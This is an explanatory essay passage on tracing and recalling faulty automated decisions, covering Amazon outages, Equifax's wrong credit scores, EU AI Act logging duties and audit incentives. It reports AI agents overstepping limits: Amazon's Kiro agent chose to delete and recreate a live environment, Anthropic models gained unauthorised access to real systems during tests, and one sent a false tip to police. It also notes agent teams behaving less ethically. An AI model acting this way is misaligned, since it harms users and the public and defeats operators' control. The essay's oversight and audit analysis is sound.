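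One of the eight programmers was the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the whole product and could change any file. The manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work. The specification made the agents choose more cautiously but did not make them test more. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions told them to consider the safety of the whole system. So making one agent responsible for the result was more useful than adding a check on every part.

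A higher score on this job is not always better, because software that treated all 100 patients would catch every case at four times the permitted cost. The statistical explanation also has weaknesses. The model that read the transcripts was given each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgements, and on the recommender the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. All the agents were Claude models. Still, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by an overlapping team, also found that teams behaved less ethically than single models across 12 tasks.

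A company should name one person for each class of unattended work. That person answers for the result from start to finish, receives the audit figures and can stop the process without asking permission. A deputy needs the same powers to cover nights and holidays. Staff at the Australian welfare department left the key Robodebt ruling unread, and a person with this job would at least have had a reason to read it.

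### Two accounts of Amazon's outages

Between December 2025 and March 2026, Amazon had several outages whose causes remain in dispute. The first interrupted a cost-tracking tool for customers of AWS, its cloud business. It lasted 13 hours, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Engineers had let Amazon's Kiro coding agent make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Stack, a senior employee told the Financial Times that such outages were "entirely foreseeable".

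Amazon blamed the outage on user error, an employee role with the wrong access settings, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change. The outage affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. Amazon still began to require a second engineer's review for access to live systems. The newspaper also reported a second AI-related incident at AWS, but Amazon told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

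In early March, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week. During one lasting nearly six hours, customers could not check out or see prices. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that a separate outage on March 2 caused about 120,000 lost orders. The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for a meeting about the site's reliability. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also stated that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the newspaper saw two versions of the note, and that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

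Amazon replied that only one of the incidents discussed involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers using AI and pointed out that the newspaper had corrected some of its first claims.

The two accounts of the incidents conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon was counting outages from about a week while the note described a trend over several months. They also differ on what counts as an AI incident. An engineer who acts on an AI tool's bad advice makes a human error, but would not have made it without the tool. Outsiders cannot settle the matter from either account, because neither gives the number of AI-assisted changes or how often they failed.

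A company can avoid this argument by recording, for every change, whether AI wrote it, recommended it or carried it out, and who approved it. It can then compare failures per 1,000 changes of each kind. But the record will be unreliable if only AI-assisted changes need a senior signature, because an engineer in a hurry has a reason not to mention the AI. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* reports an 80% target for AI use, and staff with such a target would also have a reason to overstate their use.

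A rule that covers every change to an important system avoids both problems. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon introduced such a rule for 90 days, requiring engineers on 335 critical retail systems to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it.

### What a recall needs

When someone finds a fault, the operator has to identify every item it affected. A manufacturer can trace a bad batch of steel through serial numbers. Automated decisions need equivalent records, and the software has to create them as it makes each decision because nobody can reconstruct most of these records later.

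| Question | Record that answers it |
|---|---|
| Which cases did the faulty version handle? | The version of the software, model, instructions and rules used for each case |
| What information did it have? | A copy of the inputs as they stood at the time |
| What did it decide, and why? | The output, the confidence score and any rule that applied |
| Who or what checked it? | The result of each check and the name of anyone who approved the case |
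| Where did the result go? | Every person, company or system that received it |

One case number should link all these records. If the insurer runs its own claims system but rents an AI model from a supplier, each company holds only part of a case's history. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), lists logging across such divided systems among the main difficulties.

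With a language model, the operator also has to store the original output, because the model may produce a different output if it is run again, and the supplier may have withdrawn the old version.

Storing records is usually cheap. If each of the insurer's 5,000 daily claims produced one megabyte of records, a year's worth would fit on a two-terabyte disk. Privacy is a larger concern, because the records contain medical and financial details that thieves could steal and employees could misuse. The insurer should restrict access to the records and delete them once they have served their purpose. But it has to keep them for longer than a fault could plausibly go unnoticed, which in life insurance may be many years.

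### Equifax's three weeks of wrong scores

Equifax, one of the three main American credit bureaus, sends lenders scores that help them decide whom to lend to and at what price. From March 17 to April 6, 2022, a coding error on an old server system made some of the scores wrong. That August, Equifax said publicly that fewer than 300,000 people's scores had shifted by 25 points or more. It expected that only a small number of these people had received a different credit decision.

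The size of the shift is a poor guide to the harm. If a lender refuses everyone below 620, an error of 5 points can turn a 622 into a refusal, while an error of 40 points makes no difference to someone with a score of 800. A proper recall therefore has to follow each score to the decision it influenced. The following figures are invented to show how much each record narrows the search:

| What the records show | Scores that could have caused harm |
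|---|---|
| Only the dates of the fault | 10,000,000 |
| Which scores used the faulty calculation | 2,000,000 |
| The original inputs, so that the bureau can recalculate those scores | 1,200,000 |
| Which lender received each score, and the lender's decision rules | 40,000 |

The recall begins with the log of software versions, which shows when the fault started and ended. The bureau then recalculates each suspect score with corrected code. It must use the credit file as it stood on the day of the original score, because a file may change when a borrower makes a payment or opens an account. It sends the corrected scores to the lenders that received the wrong ones, and each lender repeats its decision. In this example, 1,160,000 of the wrong scores did not affect anyone's loan.

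In the remaining 40,000 decisions, lenders may have approved loans they should have refused, refused loans they should have approved, and charged some borrowers too little or too much. Overcharging is easy to correct. Someone who borrows $25,000 over five years at 7% instead of 6% pays about $700 too much, which the lender can refund. A lender can also offer a loan to someone it wrongly refused, but that person may have lost a house to another buyer months earlier.

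The credit bureau holds most of the first three kinds of record, and the lenders hold the last. If a lender kept its final decision but not the rule behind it, neither company can complete the recall. Contracts between companies that exchange automated decisions should therefore specify what records each must keep and how quickly it must report an error. In January 2025, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Equifax to pay $15 million over its handling of disputed credit reports. The order also covered the faulty scores.

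### Rereading old logs

Logs can also reveal failures that nobody noticed at the time. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. It had reviewed more than 141,000 records, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later search of 481 million transcripts found four cases.

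Reading those transcripts at one minute each would take one person about 4,000 working years, so software has to do most of such a search. A random audit of 1,000 transcripts would have had about one chance in 120,000 of including any of the four. To find failures this rare, an operator has to search all its logs for specific signs.

A search for one kind of failure can miss others. In October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which disclosed more incidents on real websites. In one, in July, a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the delay unacceptable.

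An operator can shorten such delays by searching each day's logs automatically instead of waiting for an investigation. Whenever someone discovers a new kind of failure, the operator should add it to the daily search and search the old logs for it too.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires several of these practices, but only for "high-risk" systems. These include software used to hire people, assess their credit, decide on public benefits, or price life and health insurance. The accelerated underwriting programmes would probably qualify if an insurer used AI to run them in Europe. Systems that pay windscreen claims or release ordinary software would not.

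In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed many of the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. In the table below, a stand-alone system is one used for a listed purpose such as hiring or credit. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

| Duty | Main party responsible | Applies from |
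|---|---|---|
| Design the system to record events automatically | Supplier | December 2, 2027 (stand-alone) or August 2, 2028 (in products) |
| Keep the logs for at least six months | Supplier and user, for the logs each controls | Same dates |
| Let people understand, override and stop the system | Supplier | Same dates |
| Assign trained people with the authority to oversee it | User | Same dates |
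| Monitor its performance after sale | Supplier | August 2, 2026 |
| Report serious incidents | Supplier | August 2, 2026 |

The last two dates are open to dispute. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats both duties as having applied to AI in regulated products since August 2. But the article that defines high-risk systems applies only from the later dates, so a supplier could argue that it has no high-risk systems yet. The European Commission also has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

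Many systems already in use will be exempt for longer. If a supplier sells a system before the relevant date, the Act generally applies only once the supplier significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. A European version of Michigan's fraud software could run for more than three years before the Act required it to keep logs.

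The amendments also move AI in machinery out of most of the Act. By August 2, 2028, the Commission has to add similar requirements to the machinery rules, including logs, monitoring and incident reports. These requirements will cover AI that protects health and safety, so they would generally not apply to a monitor that only prevents a machine from making bad parts.

A supplier normally has 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it, ten if someone has died, and two if the incident is among the most widespread or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The user of a system must monitor it too, and tell the supplier about any serious incident. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Many small wrong decisions might never qualify, though together they could cost customers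 millions.

Six months is also a low minimum for keeping logs. It would be long enough for misdirected e-mails but too short for a life insurer waiting for death claims, or for a welfare agency that pursues debts from years ago.

NIST imposes no such duties, and its report mostly describes unsolved problems. Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They divide monitoring into six kinds, covering whether a system still does its job, stays available, works well for people, resists attack, follows the law and benefits society. The participants repeatedly asked for guidance on methods, and it remained unclear who should do the monitoring and how often. The report is good evidence that specialists lack agreed methods, but Rao and colleagues did not test which methods find the most errors.

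### Whether reporting duties discourage looking

A firm has to report an incident only after it becomes aware of one, so a duty to report can discourage it from looking for faults. Suppose a firm suspects a fault that it would have to disclose. An audit costs $100,000, and disclosing and repairing the fault costs $2 million. If the firm skips the audit and someone else exposes the fault later, it loses $10 million. Auditing, disclosing and repairing cost $2.1 million in total, so the firm saves money on average by skipping the audit if the chance of exposure is below 21%. Many silent failures probably have a lower chance of exposure than that.

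European law answers part of this objection by requiring suppliers to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime. A supplier that fails to do this breaks the law even if it has no incident to report. But a supplier could collect data on speed and availability without checking whether the system's decisions were right. A regulator could prevent this by requiring random audits of decisions and asking how many cases the supplier examined.

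Regulators can also change this calculation. If leniency toward firms that report their own faults cuts the cost of disclosure and repair from $2 million to $1 million, looking for faults pays once the chance of exposure is above 11%. Doubling the cost to firms that failed to look has about the same effect. American aviation has long used leniency. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, which limits the risk that people will use it to escape responsibility for serious harm.

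Publicity can penalize companies for finding their own errors, and this is harder to correct. Anthropic drew criticism for incidents it found in its own logs, while a company that never searched its logs would have had nothing to disclose, so a simple count of incidents makes the careful company look worse. It would help if companies published the number of cases they examined beside the number of errors they found. A firm that has done no audits can report zero errors, but finding none in 3,000 random audits is good evidence that a firm's errors are rare.
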